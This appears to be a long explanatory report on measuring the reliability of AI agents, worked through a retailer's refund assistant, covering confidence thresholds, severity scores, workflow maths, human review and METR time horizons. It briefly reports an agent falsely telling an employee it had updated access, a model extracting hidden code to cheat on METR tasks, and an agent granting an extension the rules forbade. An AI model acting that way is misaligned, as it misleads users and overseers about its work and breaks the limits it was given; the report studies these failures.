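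The best threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. If a clerk's review costs R and a wrong refund costs E on average, it is cheaper to let the assistant act alone when (1 − confidence) × E is less than R. The threshold is therefore

1 − R/E

If a review costs £2 and an error costs £40, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 95% (1 − 2/40). This formula assumes that the clerk always gets the answer right and that the assistant is well calibrated. If the assistant is badly calibrated but its more confident answers are still more likely to be right, the retailer can use a few hundred checked cases to find a threshold with an acceptable error rate, then confirm that rate on new cases.

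A report has to give coverage and error together, because an assistant that refers every request to a clerk makes no mistakes of its own. Pan and colleagues count a justified referral as reliable behaviour, but the retailer still has to pay a clerk to handle it. At 2,000 requests a week and 60% coverage, clerks handle 800 requests.

Confidence thresholds have worked poorly for many agents so far. On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models, selecting the most confident answers was no better than selecting at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and the improvement was modest.

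Self-reported confidence has other drawbacks. According to a review on PREreview, a site for open peer review, the wording of the question can influence the rating, and the method may miss agents that are confidently wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked for the rating after the task, but by then a refund assistant would already have sent the money. A retailer would need to ask before the payment and test the ratings it gets at that point.

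### Scoring the severity of failures

Confidence thresholds treat every mistake alike unless the retailer sets them separately for different actions. Severity scoring measures how bad the mistakes are. In the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read the record of each run and look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission, charging the wrong amount or failing to verify the customer's identity. It also rated the severity of what went wrong. The worst violation in a run counts as 0.25 if it is low in severity, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. The score is then

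safety = 1 − probability of a violation × average severity when there is one

Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64.1% of cases, with an average severity of 0.70, so its score is 1 − 0.641 × 0.70, or 0.55. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, with an average severity of 0.60, so its score is 0.96. The newer model broke rules about a tenth as often, but its violations were only slightly less severe.

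Other recent models from the leading developers also have markedly fewer violations than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violations, which is a problem for a retailer that wants to automate refunds. An agent that broke no rules on 26 independent tasks could still break one on up to about 11% of similar tasks.

Multiplying probability by severity can give very different systems the same score. For example, a refund assistant that sends an unnecessary email in 10% of runs, with a severity of 0.25, would score 0.975, and so would one that reveals a stranger's bank details in 2.5% of runs, with a severity of 1.

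Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters. Say an assistant scores 0.90 each for consistency, predictability and robustness, and 1.00 for safety, for an average of 0.925. If it then starts to cause a disaster in 1% of runs, its safety score falls to 0.99 and the average drops by only 0.0025, which a slight improvement in paraphrase handling would offset. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so better scores elsewhere can't offset any deterioration. A retailer could do the same by setting a limit for each serious type of failure, such as paying the wrong person, and refusing to launch any version that exceeds one, whatever its other scores.

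The severity scores also depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and the PREreview critic points out that nobody has fully established how reliable the judge is. People can check a sample of its verdicts, particularly on runs it marked as harmless. Detecting wrong refunds, the most common violation, doesn't require a language model, because ordinary software can compare the amount paid with the amount owed.

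## Evaluating the whole workflow

To handle a refund, the retailer's assistant has to find the order, check the policy, verify the customer, calculate the sum and make the payment, and a clerk may then approve the result. The retailer has to measure how often this whole sequence ends in a correct refund.

### From steps to finished work

If every step must succeed, and the steps fail independently of one another, the reliability of the workflow is the product of the reliabilities of its steps:

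R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Engineers call a workflow a series system if it succeeds only when every step succeeds. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, the whole workflow succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10), so it fails on about four requests in ten even though each step looks good on its own.

Checks between steps can make a workflow much more reliable. If a check at each step catches and corrects four in five errors, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and a ten-step workflow succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99^10).

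A check can do harm by rejecting correct work. If it wrongly stops 2% of correct steps, and each such stop ends the run, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 97.1%, and the reliability of the workflow drops from 90% to about 75%. *Agent Mesh* (2026), an account of safeguards for agents that build software, records several cases of this kind. One safeguard let a repair agent open only the files identified as faulty in a diagnosis. The diagnosis was wrong, so the agent couldn't read the file that was actually faulty, and it spent 107 turns without making an accepted change. Running the workflow with and without each check shows whether the check improves reliability.

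### Why multiplying can give the wrong answer

Steps in the same run share a request, a set of records and often a model, so they seldom fail independently. Suppose all ten steps fail on the same 5% of requests, perhaps because the order records are damaged. The workflow then succeeds 95% of the time. If each step instead fails on a different 5% of requests, the failures add up to 50%, and the workflow succeeds only half the time. Unless the retailer knows how the failures overlap, it can conclude only that the workflow's success rate is between 50% and 95%. With less reliable steps, the guaranteed minimum can be zero. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that this happens once the average reliability of m steps falls below 1 − 1/m, which is 90% for ten steps.

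When failures overlap on the same tasks, a series of steps succeeds more often, but any check meant to catch errors becomes weaker. A reviewing agent is very often the same model as the agent it reviews, with a different prompt. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another, and graded the results with ordinary software instead of a language model. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed.

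If two such agents each fail on 5% of refunds and their failures are independent, both would fail on 0.25% of requests. With a 90% overlap, both fail on 4.7%, about 19 times as often, so the second agent adds almost no protection. Part of the overlap may arise because the second agent works from the first one's output. But the overlap shrank significantly when the researchers gave one agent a different model, which is better evidence of shared blind spots than the overlap alone. Using a model from a different company made no further measurable difference.

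*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which analyses agents that vote on an answer, notes that different models may still share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data. If the retailer's database holds an out-of-date returns policy, three voting agents will probably agree on the wrong refund. If the voting step itself fails on 1% of requests, adding agents cannot bring the overall failure rate below 1%.

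Errors can also pass from one step to the next. In a run described in *MS-Eval* (2026), a sub-agent analysed data and returned a summary that omitted important details. The agents that prepared a spreadsheet, a Notion page and an email all relied on the summary.

The series formula is too pessimistic when agents recover from errors. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, websites refused about 13% of a lone agent's attempts to open a page. If every refusal caused the task to fail, an agent that opened five pages would succeed only half the time. Lone agents still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, since they could see the refusal and try another source. When a main agent delegated the searching to sub-agents, accuracy on affected questions was only 52% to 54%. The main agent received each sub-agent's final report but not the error messages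 behind it.

### Modelling a run as a Markov chain

A Markov chain can represent retries and recoveries, unlike a simple product of step success rates. Engineers have used Markov chains to study software reliability for decades, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies them to agents. The method sorts the recorded steps of many runs into a few states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and counts how often the agent moves from each state to every other. Each run ends in one of two further states, success or failure.

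Suppose the refund assistant has only two working states. From looking up the order, it goes on to payment 90% of the time, repeats the lookup 8% of the time and fails 2% of the time. From payment, it succeeds 95% of the time, returns to the lookup 3% of the time and fails 2% of the time. If L and P are the chances of eventual success from each state, then

L = 0.08L + 0.90P

P = 0.03L + 0.95

The solution for L is 95.7%. Multiplying 90% by 95% gives only 85.5%, which is the chance of success without repeating anything.

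For any number of states, let Q be the table of probabilities of moving between working states, s the list of probabilities of going straight from each one to success, and I the identity matrix. Then

chance of eventual success = (I − Q)⁻¹ s

chance of success within d steps = (I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1)) s

An engineer can use the second formula to choose a step limit. The refund assistant succeeds within two steps 85.5% of the time and within three steps 92.3% of the time. The engineer can also estimate how much a repair would help before building it. If a better search tool halved the failures at the lookup, and the requests that no longer failed went on to payment, the eventual success rate would rise to 96.8%.

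These answers assume that every run eventually ends in success or failure, that the starting state is known, and that the probabilities stay the same throughout a run. They also assume that the next step depends only on the current state and not on how the agent got there, which is the assumption most likely to fail. An assistant that has failed to find an order three times is probably less likely to find it on the next attempt than one that has failed once. Splitting the "retry" state into "first retry" and "later retry" would help, but every extra state requires more data.

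The method includes two tests of how well the chain fits the data. The first checks whether predictions improve when they use the previous state as well as the current one. The second compares the number of steps in successful runs with the number the chain predicts. On 15 simulated datasets in which the previous state did matter, the first test detected the problem every time and the second never did.

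In the main validation, the researchers fitted Markov chains to half of the trajectories from seven simulated agents and predicted the success rate at each step limit for the other half. The largest error was 5.3 percentage points. But a Markov chain had generated the trajectories, so this is evidence that the method can recover a Markov chain when there is one, not that real agents behave like one.

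Calculating pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, also requires assuming that repeated runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. A measured pass^k far above the chain's prediction is a sign that failures cluster on particular tasks.

### Judging whether the work is done

All of these calculations depend on knowing whether each run succeeded. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) judges this from the records that the agent leaves behind. Its test system, Thinkingbox, gives the agent a fresh copy of a business's databases, a set of tools and a simulated customer or employee to talk to. When the run ends, software compares the databases with the required final state.

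A refund run would pass only if the databases held one payment of the right amount to the right customer and a support ticket with the right status. An extra effect, such as a duplicate ticket or a change to somebody else's order, would fail the run. The agent can take any route to the required state, whether it looks the customer up by email or by order number, asks additional questions, or recovers from a failed tool call.

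Grading an agent's final message can give a very different verdict from checking what the agent did. In one Thinkingbox run, an employee with read-only access to an internal application asked for write access. The agent tried to grant it but got an error, because the employee already had an account and the agent had not first removed the old access. The agent then told the employee that it had updated the access, but the access was still read-only.

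Checking only that each tool call worked would miss some failures. In one run, a car insurance customer asked for more time to pay. The agent saw that she had already had two extensions in 12 months, the most the insurer's rules allowed, and granted a third. Every tool call succeeded, even though the agent should have refused the request. Some evaluators instead compare the calls with a reference sequence, but this can penalise an agent for reaching the right result another way.

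End-state checks also miss some failures. In 477 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks, the final message doesn't count, so an agent could pay a refund, tell the customer that it had refused, and still pass. The other 30 tasks add a requirement for the message, such as keeping a hotel's confidential classification secret. The records may also look the same whether or not the assistant verified the customer before paying, so the retailer still has to inspect some trajectories. Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments in which unauthorised actions became more common as work passed through more layers of delegation, even when agents completed more of the work.

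The method works best when a task has a single right outcome. Li and colleagues excluded tasks with several defensible resolutions. A retailer that lets its staff choose between a voucher and a partial refund would have to list every acceptable final state.

### What Thinkingbox found

Li and colleagues tested 18 models on tasks from five invented organisations: an online retailer, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk, and a consultancy's IT and HR desk. They based the tasks on confidential support cases but made up all the people and records. Each model attempted each of the 507 tasks 20 times, for 10,140 runs per model. In the results below, pass@1 is the average success rate of a single run.

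| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 89.4% | 38 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5's measured pass^20 was 47.5%. It would have been only 0.665^20, or about 0.03%, if the model had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, so its failures clustered heavily by task. The 106 tasks it never passed account for about 62% of its failed runs. For Qwen3.8-27B, the tasks it never passed account for only 22% of failed runs.

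Claude is therefore more like the gift-card assistant, whose failures a business can send to staff. Qwen is more like the erratic assistant, which suits work that someone can check and retry. The ranking also depends on the measure, as GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the study, came fifth on average success but second on pass^20.

The pass^20 figures are not fully comparable between models. Li and colleagues mostly estimated pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which biases the result upward. Claude's 47.5%, however, equals the stricter count of 241 tasks out of 507. By that count, GPT-6 Astra scored 45.6%, GPT-5.4 scored 25.2% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.5%, so Claude's lead is wider than in the published figures.

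Most failed runs looked like successes. Among 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models, 84.9% ended cleanly, with a final message that marked the work as complete and asked no question. In 80.9%, the agent had also called a tool that changes records, and in 67.2%, its last tool call had also returned no error. The database comparison found a wrong value in 78% of the failed runs, an unwanted extra effect in 43% and a missing effect in 25%.

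Li and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures to agents not recovering from a tool error or an unsuccessful search. That share may be too high, because their sorting procedure checks for tool problems first and assigns each run to the first category that fits.

Scores on a standard coding benchmark barely reflect these differences. Eight of the models also attempted HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems, and their average success rates ranged from 90.7% to 95.2%. On the business tasks, their success rates ranged from 19.3% to 66.5%.

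The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones because they had one goal, stayed cooperative, and weren't designed to misremember an order number or change their minds. But they sometimes made things up. Two language models checked 19,390 of their messages and flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they examined, so the true share may be lower. The flagged share was under 1% in conversations with one agent and 24% with another, which could have affected comparisons between models.

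The simulated customers also worded their replies differently from run to run, so the pass^20 figures reflect robustness to wording as well as repeatability. The tasks are not a random sample of office work, so a company can't take 66.5% as an estimate of how often Claude would succeed on its own requests.

### Documents that change over many edits

Each Thinkingbox run deals with one request, but people often ask an assistant to edit the same document many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) simulated this with 310 work situations in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. Each editing task comes with its reverse. For example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage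 without needing an expert to write a correct answer.

After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the best three of 19 models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Most of the damage came from sudden, large errors. Round trips that lowered a document's score by at least ten points out of 100 caused about 80% of the total loss, while others left the document almost intact. Someone who spot-checked one or two versions could easily conclude that the assistant was safe to leave unsupervised.

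Early results were also a poor guide to later ones. After one round trip, GPT-5 had preserved 91.5% of the content and Kimi K2.5 91.1%. If every later round trip had preserved the same share, the series formula would give 41% and 39% after ten. GPT-5 actually preserved 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 preserved 64.1%.

The losses depend on the kind of work. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python programs almost perfectly. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) found that when strong models only had to pass information on accurately, at least 97% of it survived six handovers. It attributes heavy losses to steps that transform the content or to weak models. Laban and colleagues tested models released up to early 2026, and scores had been rising quickly, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. A retailer could run the same round-trip test on its own price lists with the model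 it uses now.

### Reviewers as part of the system

A clerk who approves refunds can raise or lower the reliability of the whole system. If the assistant is wrong with probability e, and the clerk corrects a share d of the wrong refunds but spoils a share f of the correct ones, then

final error rate = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

If an assistant gets 5% of refunds wrong, and a clerk corrects 80% of those errors but wrongly changes 1% of the correct refunds, the final error rate is 1% + 0.95%, or 1.95%. The clerk introduces nearly half of the final errors.

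The retailer can count how often the clerk overrides the assistant, but this count leaves out errors that nobody noticed. To estimate d, a second person can recheck a random sample of approved refunds without seeing the clerk's decision. The retailer can also plant refunds with known errors. However, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how much time AI saves, warns that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are.

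Overrides are more informative if the clerk records the kind of change each one made. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for such records, separates changes that keep the agent's decision but improve its explanation from changes that replace the decision. If the clerk often improves explanations involving one policy clause, the agent may need a better template. If the clerk often replaces the decisions, that suggests the clause is ambiguous or the agent lacks information.

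Studies of reviewers give reasons to measure d instead of assuming it is high. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of people checking an agent's work. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps, participants missed small errors with large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result for 36 people who supervised a coding agent. They were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

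Reviewers may also check less carefully when they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer looked something up every time. People may not respond as strongly, but a clerk who hasn't seen a wrong refund for a month has a similar reason to check less.

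Good tools can improve review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to a claim. An AI assistant that pointed them to supporting passages cut review time by over 25% and raised accuracy by 6%.

Reviewing and correcting the assistant's work can use up much of the time it saves. Suppose the clerk spends two minutes checking each of 1,000 refunds, ten more on each error caught, and an hour on each error missed. If 5% of the refunds are wrong and the clerk catches four in five, the total is 2,000 + 400 + 600 minutes, or three minutes per refund. If the assistant's error rate doubles, the average rises to four minutes. If the clerk could process a refund alone in five minutes, the time saved falls from two minutes per refund to one.

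Systems with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

A fair test also measures how well people do the work without the system, and their results may be lower than a manager expects. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), people spent simulated workdays in roles at fictional companies. They scored 39.1% alone and 59.6% with an AI assistant, which was still below the best models' scores. They were new to these companies, so experienced staff might have done better.

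### How much people review in practice

Organisations rarely publish failure rates for the agents they use, but *Measuring Agents in Production*, which collected its data from April to November 2025, gives some evidence of how they supervise them. Of 60 survey respondents with deployed agents, 68% reported that their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Of 31 who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the output, and 52% used an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of an AI system. Only 39% compared their agents with existing software or with people doing the work.

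The same study's interviews included one company where an agent recommended fixes for live systems and engineers carried them out. Another company's agent could write bug reports but couldn't change anything. Teams that used an LLM judge sent its low-confidence cases to experts and had people check some of the high-confidence ones too.

The study covers how teams control their agents but not how often the agents fail, so it can't show whether these controls work. Some teams would have struggled to produce a failure rate. One team, whose agent helped clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals.

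People review a far smaller share of the work at the companies that develop the most advanced models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calculates from OpenAI's reporting that the company escalates between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those. The reliability of this kind of oversight depends mostly on what the monitors flag. To measure it, a company would have to plant known failures among the transcripts and have people read a random sample of those the monitors didn't flag.

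## Whether more capable models are more reliable

Developers release more capable models every few months, so a retailer whose refund assistant makes too many mistakes could wait for a better one. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because they regard reliability as a separate property that developers have to work on directly. The opposing view is that reliability follows once a model is capable enough.

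### The argument that capability is enough

An agent that succeeded on every run of every task would also be perfectly consistent, and it would be well calibrated if it always claimed to be certain. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument, but only when accuracy is perfect.

The argument partly holds below 100% too, because agents have less room to differ in consistency as they approach perfect accuracy. If an agent's average success rate is a, then pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, must be between a^k and a. At 80% average success, pass^8 can be anywhere from 17% to 80%, but at 99%, it must be between 92% and 99%.

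Evidence also suggests that reliability helps make agents capable of long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by the research non-profit METR, found that AI models have become able to complete longer tasks. It attributes this mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. The second point matters little to the retailer, whose refund requests don't get harder when a new benchmark appears. A better reply is that accuracy on the original wording of a task doesn't guarantee accuracy on a paraphrase.

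In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. A retailer with 2,000 refund requests a week would have two failures a week at 99.9% and about one a year at 99.999%. The researchers don't think agents built on language models are on track to reach this level of accuracy, though they present this as a judgement that has yet to be tested.

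### The trend in the Princeton study

To follow progress over time, the Princeton researchers combine most of their measures into one score:

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency is the average of the scores for outcomes, trajectories and the use of resources such as money and time. Robustness is the average of the scores for tool faults, altered formats and paraphrases. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, which penalises confidence that doesn't match the outcome.

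Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench's airline customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA's open-ended research questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structure of the airline tasks makes consistent behaviour easier, but they don't rule out other causes, such as benchmark difficulty.

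The final version of the study added four models released in 2026. According to Princeton University, all four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. The researchers attribute this to larger models being able to solve a task in more ways, which makes them vary more between runs. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

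These comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in size, training and developer. Rabanser and colleagues call for studies that control for such differences.

### How far the result depends on the scoring

Five of the 15 agents on Princeton University's leaderboard illustrate how the parts of the score relate to accuracy.

| Rank | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
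|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, so more accurate agents tend to be more reliable by this measure. But an agent that is ten percentage points more accurate scores only about 0.026 higher on reliability, on average.

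Much of the correlation between accuracy and reliability comes from predictability. Predictability is measured with the Brier score, which depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. For example, an agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Without predictability, the correlation between accuracy and the average of the other two parts of reliability falls to 0.55. Using the Brier score therefore weakens the researchers' own thesis by making reliability appear to follow capability more closely.

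Their treatment of robustness has the opposite effect. Twelve of the 15 agents already score at least 0.92 on robustness, so this third of the overall score has little room to rise as the models improve. Harder robustness tests might show either more progress or less.

The total score also depends on how its parts are weighted. Outcome consistency, which a customer would notice first, makes up only a ninth of the total, the same as trajectory consistency, which most customers would never see. On outcome consistency alone, the four most accurate agents have the four highest scores, from 0.81 to 0.87. The least accurate agent comes fifth with 0.80, because it fails so often that its results are consistent.

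The researchers also corrected their formula for outcome consistency. The earlier version gave a score of 0 to any task with mixed results, even one with four successes in five attempts, which scores 0.36 under the corrected formula. The general trend remained after the correction.

The overall score leaves out safety, but adding it as an equal fourth part would change little, widening the gap between the first and last agents from 0.18 to 0.19. The score also leaves out accuracy, so the agent in tenth place scores 0.76 even though it fails almost three quarters of its tasks.

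Reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, but it may still be improving fast enough for some buyers. Rabanser and colleagues calculate that if the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The data can't show whether they're right, because it covers only two years and agents that score below 0.9.

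### METR's time horizons

METR's measure tracks the success rate directly. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability. The agent itself usually works several times faster. METR times experts on software tasks, has each agent attempt the same tasks repeatedly, and fits the curve

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

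Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In March 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that long.

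METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

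For tasks near its 50% horizon, a model can succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^8 on such tasks would therefore be at least about a third, compared with 0.4% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

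### A constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from one horizon to another. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. One reason to expect this is that a longer task has more steps, any of which could end the attempt. If λ is the failure rate per minute, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

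S(t) = e^(−λt)

The longest task with a success rate of p is then ln(1/p)/λ minutes. The failure rate cancels out when one horizon is divided by another:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(1/0.8) / ln 2 = 0.223 / 0.693 = 0.32

99% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(1/0.99) / ln 2 = 0.01005 / 0.693 = 0.0145

The 80% horizon is thus about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take just under four hours, and 99% of the time on tasks that take about ten minutes.

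Measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate would imply. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they were between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, whereas a constant failure rate would imply 44 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

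This is probably because agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and their success then declines more gradually as tasks get longer. A Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ), can describe this pattern, where s sets the time scale and a κ below 1 means the failure rate falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis in which Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Those values would make the 80% horizon between about one seventh and two sevenths of the 50% horizon. The paper also reports that Ord no longer believes the failure rate is constant.

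But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this pattern even if an agent's failure rate doesn't fall during any single task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, and the agent's 50% horizon is one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is about 2.6 hours and its 80% horizon is about 38 minutes, roughly a quarter as long. The split between tasks GPT-5 always passes and tasks it always fails suggests that such differences between tasks are large.

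The choice of curve also affects the ratio. METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 after changing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Both changed because a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve. Errors in the human completion times probably lower the 80% horizon as well.

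METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on the method. For an agent with Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, assuming a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of ten minutes. Extending METR's curve to 99% gives less than half a minute. A retailer that needs 99% success therefore has to measure the agent's success rate on its own tasks.

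### Where greater capability helps

On self-contained software tasks, more capable models have become more reliable in the engineering sense, since they are more likely to complete a task of a given length. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's 50% horizon at four minutes, so Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds more often on hour-long tasks than GPT-4 did on five-minute tasks.

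Nguyen and Fithian also confirm an earlier METR finding that the curves predict new results better when they all have the same slope. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so this result provides little evidence that reliability is falling behind capability. However, they also find that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

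More capable models may also find more ways to pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs.

In the Princeton tests, newer models are better calibrated and break fewer rules, especially in customer service, but their actions and costs still vary considerably between runs.

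More capable models aren't necessarily better at handling frequent tool faults either. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested three models while making up to 60% of tool calls return an error or respond slowly. Pass@3, the chance of at least one success in three runs, barely changed, but pass^3 fell sharply. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 fell nearly twice as much as GLM-5-Turbo's, despite starting higher.

Agents sometimes fail at tasks they are able to do. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs and found that, in all 11 model families studied, failing runs gradually drifted away from the sequence of tools that successful runs shared. For tasks on which an agent sometimes succeeds, monitoring runs and correcting them when they drift might help without a more capable model. However, the claim that drift causes failure assumes that the differences between runs arise by chance.

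The evidence is weakest for work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Both tests measured quality, and only repeated runs would show whether the models fall short in the same way each time.

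## Estimating the failure rate of live work

Unlike benchmark tasks, the requests that reach the refund assistant don't come with an answer key. Nobody knows which of last month's refunds were wrong until someone checks them, and the retailer can't afford to check them all, so it has to estimate its failure rate from a sample.

### Why complaints do not give a rate

Complaints are easy to collect, but they reveal only the failures that customers notice and report. Suppose the assistant handles 8,000 requests in a month and the retailer receives 40 justified complaints. The failure rate is 1% (80 failures) if half of the customers who got a wrong result complained, and 5% (400 failures) if one in ten did. The retailer can't tell from complaints alone which rate is correct, and customers who received too much money have little reason to report it.

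Thumbs-down clicks can't give a failure rate, partly because a customer may click when the assistant has correctly refused a refund. Incident reports describe failures in more detail, but they can't give a rate either unless we also know how many tasks the system handled.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan et al., 2026) describes a Netflix system that writes short messages telling viewers why they might like a title. During a five-week test on tens of millions of members, no user escalated a problem with the quality of these messages. Yet Netflix's weekly human reviews repeatedly found faults, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared surface-level tags but came from very different cultural contexts.

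### Auditing a random sample

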